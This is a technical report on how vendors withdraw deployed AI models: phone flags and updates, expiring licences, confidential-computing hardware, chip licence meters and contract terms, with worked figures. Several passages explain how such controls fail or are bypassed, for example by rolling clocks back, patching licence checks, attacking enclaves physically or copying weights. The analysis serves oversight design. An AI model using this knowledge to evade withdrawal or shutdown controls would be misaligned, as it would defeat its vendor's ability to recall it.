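| Group | F, day 7 | F, day 30 | F, day 180 | Still on, day 7 | Still on, day 30 | Still on, day 180 |
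|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0m | 0 | 0 |
| Late | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 3.0m | 0.6m | 0 |
| Blocked | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 5.0m | 4.0m | 4.0m |
| Past support | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.1m | 1.4m | 1.4m |
| Offline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0m | 3.0m | 3.0m |
| **All** | | | | **15.1m** | **9.0m** | **8.4m** |

People who postpone system updates don't usually stop their phones from fetching settings, so the late group almost disappears within a month. A flag also reaches many more of the phones past support than a system update does. Google disabled Take a Message on Pixel phones that no longer got Android updates, though it may have used an app update instead of a flag. The example still counts a fifth of this group as unreached, assuming that some old software was written before the flag existed. In the blocked group, the flag still works if the owner or administrator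 has only refused system updates, but a firewall that cuts off the vendor's servers stops both the flag and the updates.

After a week, the feature still works on 15 million phones if it is withdrawn with the flag, while the old model remains on 85 million if it is withdrawn with the system update. After six months, those numbers fall to 8 million and 33 million. Almost all of the flag's effect comes in the first month.

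But the two totals count different things. The flag removes no weights, so on day 180 the old model is still on all 100 million phones, and other software on the phone may be able to load it. The system update has removed it from 67 million. The flag may be enough if the fault lies in one feature, such as a summary that misreports the news. But if the danger is what someone could do with the weights themselves, the 8 million figure does not measure it. A vendor that has both methods should use the flag on the first day and then send the update.

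### Devices that never reconnect

Neither method reaches the 3 million offline phones. The weights and the processor don't wear out on a schedule the vendor controls, so a phone that never reconnects keeps a working model for as long as the phone works, unless the vendor built in an expiry date before delivery.

The software refuses to load the model after an expiry date stored alongside it. The vendor keeps extending this date while the phone is online. To withdraw the model, the vendor stops extending the date.

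In the example, suppose that every phone must renew at least once every 90 days, and that the vendor refuses all renewals of the old model from day 0. By day 90 the old model has stopped on every phone where the rule is enforced. F is then 1 in all five groups, including the offline phones and those past support, and R(180) falls from 0.33 to 0. In practice, some copies would keep running, because an owner might set the clock back or change the software that checks the date. The weights would also stay on the disk. Even when no model is being withdrawn, a phone that has spent three months without a connection would lose a working feature for no safety reason.

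Vendors of on-premises software have long sold licences that expire, but mainstream on-device models with an expiry date are hard to find. The closest case is Chrome's rule that it deletes Gemini Nano after a device has failed to meet the eligibility conditions for 30 days. A capable laptop whose owner keeps using the model could meet those conditions for years, so the rule serves to clear out unused files. Google doesn't say whether Chrome counts days when the computer is offline, and it mentions no limit on how long Gemini Nano works offline on Android.

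A vendor can't add an expiry date afterwards to a phone that never reconnects, since the phone would need an update to get it.

### Copies that have left the device

The formula counts devices, so it leaves out any weights that someone has copied elsewhere. The total number of residual copies is N × R(t) + C, where N is the number of devices and C is the number of usable copies outside them. No update, flag or deletion rule applies to those outside copies, because the vendor's software isn't running where they are stored. An expiry date doesn't help either if the copy runs in a program that ignores it.

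C can also grow while R(t) shrinks. If we assume that one owner in a million copied the model before the withdrawal, there would be 100 copies, far fewer than 33 million phones. But any of those 100 people could publish the file, after which the model would be as hard to recall as an open-weight one. People can also make new copies from phones that still hold the old model, so a slow update makes both C and R(t) larger.

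How easily this happens depends on whether the vendor has protected the file. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) made the first large count in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, published at USENIX Security in 2021. They collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. A program searched each app for machine-learning libraries and model files, then measured how random the bytes in each model file looked, since encrypted data looks almost perfectly random. They counted a model as protected only if it was encrypted.

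Sun and colleagues found 1,468 apps with a model on the device, and 602 of those (41%) had no protection. Protection was least common on Google Play, where only 26% of apps protected their models, compared with 59% on Tencent My App and 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant. Of 6,522 individual models, 4,254 were unprotected, which is 65%, although the paper gives 77%. They also tested apps that encrypted their models, and obtained the models from 66% of the apps tested.

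They also found that many apps shared models sold by specialist companies. One encrypted model turned up in 81 apps. In 60 cases, different companies were using the same licence, and 12 companies shared one of these licences. A supplier recalling such a model couldn't rely on its customer list, because some companies with the model may never have bought it.

These numbers are now history. The models mostly recognised faces, identity cards and bank cards, and the apps came from before phones had built-in language models. Recent work is closer to the present but still doesn't give a rate for language models:

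- *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) examined 1,137 model files and related items from Apple's own systems. In 368 of them (32%) the learned numbers were readable, with no encryption that the study's software recognised.
- *TZ-LLM* (2025) deals with language models on phones and warns that they can leak to untrusted users. For how often protection is missing, it relies on an earlier study, which found that most apps left their models completely unprotected.
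- *LM-Scout* (2025) found that 127 of 181 Android apps that use language models failed to restrict access properly. This concerns people using the model behind an app without permission, and nobody needs a copy of the weights for that.

The Apple study probably doesn't cover Apple's main language model. The readable weights total about 370 MiB. Spread over the 3 billion parameters of Apple's smaller on-device model, that would be about one bit per parameter, too little for a usable model of that kind. The study therefore shows that Apple leaves many small models unencrypted, but it leaves open whether Apple protects the main language model.

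*LM-Scout* reports that two of the apps were no longer on Google Play, but their servers still answered requests. Removing the apps had stopped new downloads but had not cut off access to the models, even though the models ran on servers and could have been switched off.

The survey *SoK* judges the existing defences to be partial and costly, and lists generative AI on phones as a subject for future research. A vendor therefore has no measured rate from which to estimate C for a language model. The vendor can estimate how many phones still have the old version, but it is safer to assume that at least one copy exists elsewhere.

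## Licences that expire on the customer's own servers

Some vendors of on-premises AI sell a licence lease, which lets the customer run the software until a stated date. They can withdraw the model by declining to renew the lease. On-device models mostly lack such an expiry date.

### How a model stops without any contact

The vendor writes a short file with the customer's identity, the features it may use, and the licence's start and end dates. It adds a digital signature, a number calculated from the file's contents with a secret key that only the vendor has. The software contains a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't create one. Before the software runs the model, it checks the signature and compares the dates with the machine's clock, neither of which needs a network connection. If the customer changes the end date in the file, the signature no longer matches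 and the software won't run.

Speechmatics, which sells speech recognition that customers run on their own machines, publishes a sample licence file. It contains a customer name, a list of features, a signed token and two dates a year apart. The licence ends at midnight UTC on the expiry date, after which the software keeps running but no longer transcribes audio. If the customer restarts it with an invalid licence, it exits, according to Speechmatics' *Troubleshooting*. The log then shows how long ago the licence expired.

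A Speechmatics licence can also cover only some languages, and the software rejects requests for the others. If the model for one language proved faulty, Speechmatics could presumably leave that language out of the next licence and renew the rest.

Metered software, by contrast, has to report its usage to the vendor's servers, and it stops when it can't reach them. The vendor can cut it off much faster, but the customer can't use it on an isolated network.

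### Microsoft's connected and disconnected containers

Microsoft sells some of its AI services in both forms. Each comes as a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run on a customer's server.

Microsoft licenses its connected containers to run only in contact with Azure, its cloud service. They send Azure their type, version and amount of use, but not the customer's data. According to Microsoft's *Install and run Azure Translator container*, the translation container reports every 10 to 15 minutes. If it can't connect, it tries ten times at the same interval and then stops answering requests until the connection returns. A customer who cuts the connection can therefore keep using the container for roughly 100 to 150 minutes.

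Microsoft may also be able to stop a single connected container. Peters (2025) reported in *Error while running Invoice and General Document docker containers* that two containers for reading documents failed on 9 April 2025 with the message "This container image is expired", while two others kept working with the same key. This is only weak evidence that Microsoft retired those two models on purpose, because it comes from one user and the log also included a message about a mismatched key.

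The disconnected containers need no contact with Microsoft once the customer has set them up. The company offers them for speech recognition, speech synthesis, translation, text analysis, and reading images and documents. The list doesn't include a general-purpose language model.

Microsoft must first approve the customer. It accepts only organisations that have an enterprise agreement or an equivalent and that it regards as strategic customers or partners. The applicant explains on a form why it has to work offline, for example because the site has no internet or because regulations forbid sending data to the cloud. Microsoft replies within 10 business days and may refuse if the justification is invalid or if the form came from a personal email address. This screening also gives Microsoft a list of the organisations that hold its models, the kind of record O'Brien and colleagues advised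 developers to keep.

After approval, the customer buys a yearly plan, downloads the container and starts it once with a network connection to fetch the licence file. The container needs that file every time it starts after that. It writes its usage records to a folder on the customer's machine, so Microsoft cannot see them in real time.

Microsoft charges the full yearly price at the start. If a customer turns off automatic renewal, the plan ends on its displayed end date. Microsoft's general instructions refer to a calendar year, but its answers to common questions count the year from the day the customer created the Azure resource, so a customer should go by the date in its own licence file.

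Microsoft's licensing terms also provide for shorter trial licences, which cost one month's share of the yearly price and can renew automatically up to twice, for a total of three months. The terms don't specify whether the customer needs a new licence file each month or gets one file for all three. If one file covers all three months, Microsoft can't use the monthly renewals to withdraw the model.

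Microsoft's *Containers in disconnected (offline) environments* says the licence file has an expiration date, after which it is "invalid to run the container". So the container should fail to start after that date. The instructions don't mention a grace period or explain whether a container that is already running also stops, which matters because a server can run for months without a restart.

In a support question, *How to extend validity of disconnected container license?*, Ghosh (2024) quoted a warning from a customer's container that its licence would expire in three days, at midnight on 11 February. The software evidently checks the expiry date against the clock before the licence ends, but the exchange doesn't record what happened at midnight. Anyone who relies on this expiry to withdraw a model should first test it on a container that is already running.

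Microsoft also uses the licence file as the key that decrypts certain files inside the container, though it doesn't specify whether the weights are among them. When Microsoft changes those files in a new version, the customer may need a new licence file to start that version.

Microsoft can also retire an old version by refusing to license it again. In *503 Error When Downloading Azure TTS License for Disconnected Containers*, santoshkc (2024), posting from a Microsoft vendor account, explained that some customers couldn't download a licence for their speech-synthesis containers because Microsoft had stopped supporting versions 2.19 and earlier on 29 February 2024. They had to update before they could get a new licence. Refusing a licence lets Microsoft withdraw one version and keep the customer, but it takes effect only when the customer next needs a licence file.

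### What other vendors' licences control

Cohere licenses its language models to run on customers' servers, but the licence key seems to control only the download. Cohere's *Private Deployment* describes it as a key for "authenticating and pulling model containers". In *Deploying Models in Private Environments*, the customer enters the key as both username and password, downloads the container, and may then copy the container into an air-gapped network. The sample commands for running the model don't include a licence, and Cohere doesn't describe an expiry check. If there is none, cancelling the key stops new downloads but leaves existing copies working.

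Cohere's contract gives it more control than its documented software does. In July 2026, Cohere updated its terms for customers who buy through a partner company. The updated terms make the licence revocable and allow Cohere to build in measures against unauthorised use. When the licence ends, the customer must stop using the models immediately, delete them within five days, and certify the deletion if Cohere asks. Cohere can also audit the customer on ten days' notice until a year after the contract ends.

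The customer has to carry out the deletion, and Cohere may have to wait before it can require this. Cohere can terminate the contract for a serious breach only if the customer fails to correct it within 14 days, although Cohere can suspend access sooner for unauthorised or illegal use. The termination clause covers breach and insolvency but not a dangerous fault in the model, so for such a fault Cohere would have to rely on the word "revocable" or on the customer's willingness to help.

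Doubleword uses an expiring token for Takeoff, its software for running language models. According to Doubleword's *Running Takeoff in Airgapped environments*, Takeoff normally tries to check its licence online at each launch. For an offline server, the customer starts Takeoff on a connected machine and copies the resulting token to the server. The token lasts as long as the licence. Doubleword says the customer can transfer it to any machine without internet access, so the token doesn't appear to be tied to one server. The expiry applies only to Takeoff, so a customer who can read the model's weights can still load them into another program.

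NVIDIA's licence system covers software for sharing a graphics processor among virtual machines, not AI models, but it shows that a short lease can be misleading. Each virtual machine borrows a licence from a licence server. If a machine loses power before returning its licence, the licence stays assigned to it for seven days, according to NVIDIA, though the administrator can shorten that period. GE offers similar leases for its industrial software, which administrators can set to between 7 and 54 days, with a default of 21, according to GE's *Modifying Lease Expiry Period*.

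But the customer can run the licence server itself. NVIDIA's on-premises version has no connection to the company. An administrator manually loads a file onto it that, in recent releases, is valid for three years after download. The server can keep issuing seven-day leases until that file expires, unless the licences in it end sooner. How fast a vendor could withdraw something therefore depends on the length of the lease the vendor issues, not the one the customer's own server renews.

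### How long a copy outlasts the decision to withdraw it

Suppose a lease lasts L days and the customer renews it every r days, where r is no longer than L. When the vendor decides to stop renewing, the current lease is between 0 and r days old, so it has between L − r and L days left. If the decision is equally likely to fall at any point between two renewals, the average is halfway between those limits:

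**Average delay = L − r/2**

If a licence lasts L days and is renewed every r days, a customer that loses its connection at the worst time, just before a renewal, has L − r days left. This is the longest outage through which the vendor can guarantee that the model will keep working. It is also the shortest possible delay in withdrawing the model, because the software can't distinguish a refusal from an outage when no new licence arrives in either case. Every extra day of guaranteed outage protection therefore adds a day to the minimum delay.

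The table applies this to four arrangements. The last one adds a 30-day grace period, during which the software keeps working after the lease expires. A grace period adds its full length to both the delay and the outage protection.

| Lease | Renewed | Copy runs on for | Average delay | Guaranteed outage protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | At expiry | 0 to 365 days | 182.5 days | 0 days |
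| 30 days | Daily | 29 to 30 days | 29.5 days | 29 days |
| 60 days | Every 30 days | 30 to 60 days | 45 days | 30 days |
| 365 days, plus 30 days' grace | At expiry | 30 to 395 days | 212.5 days | 30 days |

If a yearly licence is renewed only at expiry, a vendor that decides to revoke it waits six months on average for it to run out, and the customer loses the model at once if renewal fails. A 30-day lease renewed daily cuts the vendor's average wait to about a month and gives the customer 29 days to fix a failed renewal.

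The average delay equals the outage protection plus half the renewal interval. So the vendor and the customer should first agree on how long an outage the model has to survive, and then renew as often as they can. An air-gapped site can't easily renew daily, because somebody has to bring each new file in through an approved transfer. If it renews every 30 days, it needs a 60-day lease for about the same protection, and the average delay rises to 45 days.

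If a copy can reach the vendor's renewal server, the vendor can stop it sooner than the formula suggests. The server could send an explicit order to stop, and a copy that checks in daily would then stop within a day. The rest of the lease would only protect against outages. A customer could still block the connection and run the model until the lease expired, so the vendor would have to plan for up to L days of continued use in that case.

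Expiring licences help little in an emergency, because the vendor has to set the expiry date before it knows about the danger. If Microsoft discovered a serious fault in a disconnected container the day after a customer renewed for a year, the licence would remain valid for another 364 days. In its Azure terms, Microsoft promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service, but allows faster removal for security or legal reasons. That exception may give Microsoft the right to act quickly, but Microsoft can't change the date in a file on an offline server, so it would have to ask the customer to stop using the container.

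### The clock problem

An offline server takes the date from its own clock, which the customer's administrator can set. If the administrator turns the clock back far enough, an expired licence appears valid again. The licence file's signature doesn't prevent this, because the file is unchanged. The software can store the latest time it has read from the clock and refuse to run if the clock later shows an earlier one, but the customer controls that stored time too.

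To stop people from winding the clock back, NVIDIA denies a licence to any virtual machine whose clock differs from the licence server's by more than 10 minutes. A customer who runs both machines can avoid this check by changing both clocks. The check also blocks some honest customers. NVIDIA says a common cause of the error is a machine that failed to adjust when daylight saving time began or ended.

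The customer also controls the program that checks the date, so someone with full access to the server and enough skill could alter it to skip the check. Encrypting the files makes this harder for a person who has never had a licence, but it does less to stop a former customer, because the key in an expired licence file presumably still decrypts the files it came with. Vendors can move the check and the keys into protected hardware, which the next section covers.

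Even without such hardware, an expiry date stops a copy that the customer has forgotten about, or one on a server whose administrator left years ago, as long as the clock is right. Most companies also have little reason to tamper with software from a vendor they still depend on. But the vendor shouldn't expect a date in a file to stop a customer that has decided to keep a withdrawn model.

### When an expiry stops essential work

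Customers object that a paperwork mistake can cause a licence to expire and shut down something they depend on. NetApp's *CVO shutdown due to BYOL to capacity license conversion failure* describes a case in which two storage servers both shut down at midnight on 23 May 2025. Their logs showed that the subscription had expired on 22 April. Having a second server didn't help, because the expiry stopped both. NetApp attributes the problem to a failed conversion from one type of licence to another, so the customer may well have intended to continue.

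A hospital that relied on offline speech recognition or translation could have the same problem. Microsoft offers no service-level agreement (a promise of reliability) for its disconnected containers, because the customer controls the machines they run on. The section on law covers whether a vendor may lawfully disable software in such a case.

Early warnings are the remedy with the least drawback, because they don't delay a withdrawal. NVIDIA (2021) stated that it sends the first renewal notices 90 to 120 days before expiry. Ghosh's customer, which was testing a Microsoft container for use on an air-gapped network, had only two days left when Ghosh asked for help. A Microsoft employee replied that trials last three months. After that, the customer could buy an annual licence or continue testing with a connected container, though the second option wouldn't work at a site without a connection.

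Some vendors add a grace period. According to *License Expiration* by Veeam, which sells backup software, the product keeps all its functions for 60 days after a rental licence expires and for 30 days after a subscription to one of its products expires, but evaluation licences have no grace period. A grace period can fail. Liferay, which makes software for company websites, explains that its licensing service treated a restarted container as a new server and no longer detected that the server was in its grace period. The customer had to store an identification file permanently to prevent this. AI vendors that ship their models in containers would have to avoid the same mistake.

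A vendor can also slow the software down instead of stopping it. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* describes an older release in which a virtual machine without a licence loses performance after 20 minutes and again after 24 hours. This puts pressure on a customer that hasn't paid but leaves it time to fix the problem. Slowing down a dangerous model is a poor way to withdraw it, because it would still answer requests.

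Longer licence terms mean fewer renewals that can go wrong, but the vendor may have to wait longer for the last copy to expire, up to three years with a three-year licence file.

A vendor might reasonably want to give 30 extra days to a customer who pays late, but none to a customer with a dangerous model. Offline software can't distinguish the two cases, because in both it has an expired licence and no new one. The vendor therefore has to choose one grace period for both cases before delivering the software.

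## Locked hardware that keeps the weights from the customer

An expiry date in a licence file works only if the customer doesn't tamper with the program that checks it. Encrypting the weights has a similar weakness. It protects the file on disk, but the server must decrypt the weights to run the model, and an administrator with full access can then read them from memory. Vendors can prevent this with confidential computing, a set of processor features that keep code and data encrypted in memory so that the machine's owner can't read them. Google uses it when it places Gemini on customers' own servers.

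### How a customer can run a model it can't read

On an ordinary server, the operating system, the software that manages virtual machines and anybody with physical access can all get at the weights while the model runs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe two features that together keep them out. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect the main processor's memory, and a confidential mode on NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) extends that protection to the chips that do most of the calculation. A vendor can use them to deliver a model in six steps:

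1. The vendor encrypts the weights, delivers the encrypted file and keeps the key.
2. The customer's server starts a confidential virtual machine, a computer simulated in software whose memory the processor encrypts. The server's own operating system never has the key to that memory, and the processor detects attempts to alter it.
3. The GPUs start in confidential mode. The hardware then encrypts whatever travels between the processor and the GPUs, or from one GPU to another.
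4. The processor and the GPUs each produce an attestation. The processor's report includes a measurement of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch, a fingerprint that changes if anyone changes the software. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, so the customer can't forge it.
5. The vendor's key server compares the reports with the hardware and software it has approved. If they match, it sends the virtual machine the key to the weights.
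6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and loads them onto the GPUs. The customer's staff send prompts and get answers, but never see the file.

A vendor can withdraw the model by refusing to release the key, but only when a server requests the key. A virtual machine that already has the key keeps running until it restarts, unless the vendor's software makes it request the key again.

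An isolated server can still check its own hardware, since NVIDIA provides tools for local as well as remote attestation, but it can't get a key from a key server. The vendor must therefore install the key before delivery, inside security hardware that releases it only to approved software. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* proposes binding weights to a single device in much the same way. Once the machine holds the key, the vendor can no longer withhold it.

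Attestation identifies the software that started, so the report will still match if the approved software has a flaw that exposes the weights. Locking the weights also doesn't stop the customer from recording the model's answers and training another model on them.

### What the protection costs

Encryption takes time, and a vendor might ship unprotected weights if protection halved the model's speed. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured the difference on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs by running each workload with and without protection and keeping everything else the same.

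| Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software | Under 1% |
| Large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| One GPU, standard software | About 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The large model was MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters. It lost more on eight GPUs than on four because the GPUs exchange more data, and the hardware has to encrypt all of it.

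The big loss with standard software comes instead from delays in sending instructions to the GPU. Each instruction from the main processor takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and standard software can send many small instructions for each piece of text the model writes. In a test program that Asad and Grunseid wrote to isolate this effect, one step of text generation needed about 181 instructions and took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. When they recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as a single instruction, the protection added only 4% to the time. A customer that sees a loss of a third should therefore check its software before concluding that the chips are the cause.

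Loading the weights also takes longer, but not by enough to matter. Encrypted transfers ran at about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU. At that rate, a one-terabyte model spread over eight GPUs would load in about 13 seconds, if all eight loaded at once and the disks could keep up.

Results on NVIDIA's older chips are similar. Chrapek (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that H100 GPUs lost 4–8% of their throughput. The loss shrank as inputs grew and the GPU handled more requests together. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the throughput gap stayed fairly stable as load rose, but the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests. A customer may therefore need some spare capacity for busy times.

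Asad and Grunseid assumed the system was secure and measured only its performance loss, leaving out the time that attestation and start-up take. Still, a loss of 1–3% is too small to justify shipping readable weights to a customer that has suitable hardware.

### Cirrascale's Gemini server

In April 2026 Cirrascale Cloud Services, a San Diego company that runs AI hardware for other firms, announced that it would supply Gemini on a single server that customers can keep in their own buildings, disconnected from the internet. Dell makes the server, which contains eight NVIDIA GPUs, and Google certifies it. The service began as a preview, with general release planned for June or July.

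Most of the public detail about its protections comes from Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, whose interview appeared in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). He made four claims:

- The model sits only in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. "As soon as the power is off, the model is gone," he said.
- If anyone violates the confidential computing, the server shuts down and stores a marker of the violation. It then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.
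- To load a new version of Gemini, the server has to connect to Google, but it can use a private link. VentureBeat describes this connection as brief.
- A customer that can never allow a connection gets a new server with the new version. Driggers guarantees that no data will remain on the old one.

Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) also reports that the model stays in memory and that the server turns itself off if someone intrudes. But it attributes these claims to Cirrascale too, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

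Google confirms the central protection in its *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, which says that confidential virtual machines and remote attestation protect the weights in use. The documentation doesn't mention the tamper marker, and its description of the product is hard to reconcile with a server that has no connection.

Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, explains that Google sells its on-premises cloud in two forms. The air-gapped form is disconnected and runs on hardware that Google supplies. The connected form runs on the customer's own hardware, with software that Google manages. Cirrascale's server looks like the connected form, for which Google Cloud's *how it works* specifies a Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs that the customer has to buy before ordering Gemini. But the connected form needs a constant internet connection,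 whereas Cirrascale offers a fully air-gapped deployment, and Driggers insists that the hardware belongs to Cirrascale or the customer, not Google. Cirrascale may be selling a variant that Google hasn't described publicly. A customer that needs an isolated server should find out which product it would get.

Driggers promised the full Gemini, but Google's documentation for the connected product lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a line of faster and cheaper models.

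Driggers's claim that the model exists only in memory may be true only of readable weights. Google's specification includes six 15.36-terabyte drives to store data for the confidential virtual machines that serve Gemini. Those drives have ample room for an encrypted copy of the weights, although Google doesn't say whether they hold one. If they do, cutting the power would stop the model but leave the encrypted copy in the building.

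If a server at an isolated site starts serving Gemini again by itself after a power cut, it must have kept an encrypted copy of the weights and some way to unlock them. If it can't resume by itself, every power cut withdraws the model until somebody reconnects the server or delivers another one. A hospital or a bank would find that hard to accept, even with the backup power supplies that Google requires.

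Google's documentation covers a server that is always online and doesn't explain how the model reloads without a connection. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* lists attestation and model downloads among the traffic that the customer's firewall must let through, and Google tells customers to call their representative if the model's endpoint goes down. Neither VentureBeat nor Network World reports an answer from Driggers. Anyone who relies on a power cut to withdraw the model needs that answer in writing, and so does any customer who can't do without the model.

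### Copying, tampering and stopping at will

A locked server might prevent the customer from copying the weights, stop the model when somebody tampers with the machine, or let the vendor stop the model at any time. Public descriptions of such servers tend not to distinguish these functions, but only the third requires contact with the vendor.

The server can prevent copying with only its own hardware and a key stored inside it. A copy taken from the disk won't run on another machine, which makes locked hardware much more useful than an encrypted file alone. Because fewer copies escape, a later withdrawal is likely to miss fewer of them.

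But researchers have published physical attacks on this kind of protection, and Intel and AMD have replied that they didn't design it to stop such attacks. VentureBeat's statement that even physical possession of the server gives no access to the model is therefore too strong. An on-premises customer may have the server in its own building for years with nobody from the vendor present, so the vendor is relying partly on the chips and partly on the customer having more to lose than to gain from an attack.

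Shutdown on tampering also works offline, because the server can detect the violation and cut its own power. This protects the vendor against a dishonest customer, but a bank that uses its server as agreed will never set off the mechanism, even if the vendor later learns that the model is dangerous. An isolated server can't report that it has shut down, so the vendor may learn of an attempted theft only when the machine comes back for repair. If the mechanism goes off by mistake, the customer loses its model until a replacement arrives.

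Stopping the model at will is harder, because an isolated server receives no signal when the vendor decides to withdraw the model. However good its hardware is, the server will behave as it would have if the vendor had left the model alone. To stop the model, the vendor must either get a message through to the server or build in a stopping point before delivery and then decline to extend it.

The attestation service for Google's connected server maintains a heartbeat, a regular exchange of messages between the server and Google. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the confidential virtual machines shut down until it returns. In the terms of the previous section, the server has a 30-minute lease that Google continually renews. Google presents this as a security check, but it could presumably end the heartbeat on purpose and stop the model in about half an hour. The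 model also stops if the customer loses its internet connection for longer than that.

Microsoft's connected containers also stop when they lose contact, but Google's version should be harder to bypass. Microsoft's check runs in ordinary software on the customer's machine. Google's attestation covers both the virtual machines and the software that hosts them, so a customer that altered the software would fail the check.

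Google has other controls while the server is online. It deploys and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, and the customer's administrators add and remove models with commands that go through Google Cloud, according to Google Cloud's *Create and manage endpoints*. Google could therefore probably refuse to deploy a version it had withdrawn, or replace it. A customer that cuts the connection loses the model. This makes the arrangement effective but also unusable on a submarine or a classified network.

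### Expiry built into the chip

For an isolated server, a vendor could put an expiry check inside the confidential virtual machine. The customer couldn't remove the check without changing the software's measurement and losing access to the key. This fixes one weakness of ordinary licence files, but the customer could still set the clock back. Google's connected server gets the time from Google's time servers. An isolated server has no outside source that the vendor can trust, so its hardware has to count something that the customer can't reverse.

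*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes counting a chip's clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace its work. The design builds on earlier proposals for offline licensing, under which an AI chip works only with an up-to-date digital licence. Petrie aimed to make smuggled chips useless and to let governments halt dangerous training, so the licences come from a regulator, but the mechanism would also suit a model vendor.

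Each licence is a small signed file that contains an allowance of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a licence number. When the chip starts, its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) checks for a licence. It verifies that the signature is genuine, that the licence is for this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before. If so, it records the number permanently and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and does no more calculations unless it finds another licence.

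Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip that runs at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second would use that up in about six to eight days. The owner of an air-gapped site could still get licences by collecting the chips' identity numbers, sending them to the regulator by email or through a website, and carrying the licence files back in.

With a meter instead of an expiry date, the customer gains nothing by changing the server's clock. But no calendar date ends the licence, so a customer can save unused licences and run the chip on them long after the regulator has stopped issuing more. Petrie suggests that the regulator require an attestation that the chip has used its old licences before issuing new ones. This limits the stockpile but can't eliminate it, because the site needs some licences in reserve. In the simplest version of the design, the chip loses the rest of its current licence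 when it powers off, so a site with unreliable electricity needs several spares. Four spare one-week licences, plus the one in use, would let the model run for up to five weeks after a decision to withdraw it.

The chip's permanent memory sets another limit. To stop anyone from using a licence twice, Petrie would record each one in memory whose bits can be set but never reset, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence takes one bit, 100 spare bits allow one licence every 18 days over a five-year working life, and 50 allow one about every 36 days. Each power cut also uses up a licence. To be able to withdraw a model within a week, a vendor would need more of this memory or a design that asks for fresh permission every time the chip starts. Petrie describes such a design, but at an isolated site somebody would have to carry every request out and every answer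 back.

Petrie thought existing chips might be able to do this with a firmware update. The chips would need to reject unapproved firmware, block downgrades to older versions, and have some memory that the owner can't alter. NVIDIA's public description of the H100 implies that it has all three, but doesn't indicate how much of the memory is free. A flaw in any approved version would remain exploitable on chips that never update, which is a particular problem for isolated sites.

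Petrie acknowledges that the design is open to physical attack, but argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat across thousands of chips. That is a good answer for export controls, because a smuggler needs thousands of working chips, but a poor one for a model vendor, because one successful attack on one server is enough to release the weights. The copied weights will then run on chips that need no licence, so the expiry is only as strong as the protection against copying.

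Later proposals for hardware-enabled guarantees, which are chip features that enforce rules on how the owner may use the chip, cover more than expiry. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that limit or deactivate themselves outside an authorised area, lock if someone tampers with them, and periodically confirm to a trusted authority that they haven't been tampered with. It presents these features as a supplement to export controls and doesn't claim perfect security. The periodic confirmation is more like Google's heartbeat than Petrie's meter, because the authority has to receive it. The operating licences in *The Open-Weight Paradox* are closer to Petrie's design, because the hardware can check them offline.

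Companies have built much of what these designs need, mostly for other purposes. NVIDIA restricted its chips to discourage cryptocurrency mining as early as 2021. Petrie considers this harder than licensing because the chip had to detect what kind of work it was doing. GPUs with a confidential mode and signed attestations are now on sale. Google's server shuts down if attestation fails, but Google's instructions for it don't describe an expiry that would work offline.

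Some newer products give the controls to the customer instead. Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* (2026) describes a system for running AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) on isolated networks. The system works with Fortanix software that attests the processor, the GPU and their firmware. Spectro Cloud is also adding an NVIDIA feature that enforces limits on the agents from a separate chip, so it can stop an agent that has escaped its software restrictions. The customer's staff set those limits. The same kind of hardware could enforce a vendor's expiry date, but the vendor would have to hold the signing key. A customer that bought an isolated system to keep control of it would have to agree to that before delivery.

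## What the vendor can still do on an air-gapped network

If a vendor delivers a model to an air-gapped network without a built-in expiry, its control over the model depends on what the customer has promised and whom the customer lets into the building. Google has published the promises it asks customers to make. A lawsuit over Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has produced an unusually detailed public account of what a vendor can do once its model runs on classified US networks.

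### The promises in Google's contract

Google sells the disconnected form of its on-premises cloud with either Google or the customer operating the installation. Who operates it affects withdrawal more than anything else in the *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*.

A customer that runs the software itself gets a licence for the length of its subscription. It may make a reasonable number of copies for backup and archiving, which makes sense at a site that can't simply download the software again. When the subscription ends, it must stop using the software and delete every copy, including the backups. Google gives no figure for "reasonable", but it requires the customer to track who has custody of the hardware and storage media that hold its models, so a customer that complies should be able to find the copies it has to delete.

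Google notifies the customer of each new release, and the customer must install it within 30 days. If a model that came with the software proved faulty, Google could presumably issue a release that replaced or omitted it. A customer who hadn't installed that release after 30 days would be in breach of contract, but the old software would keep working. The only specific consequence Google sets for missing the deadline is that it accepts no liability for the resulting harm.

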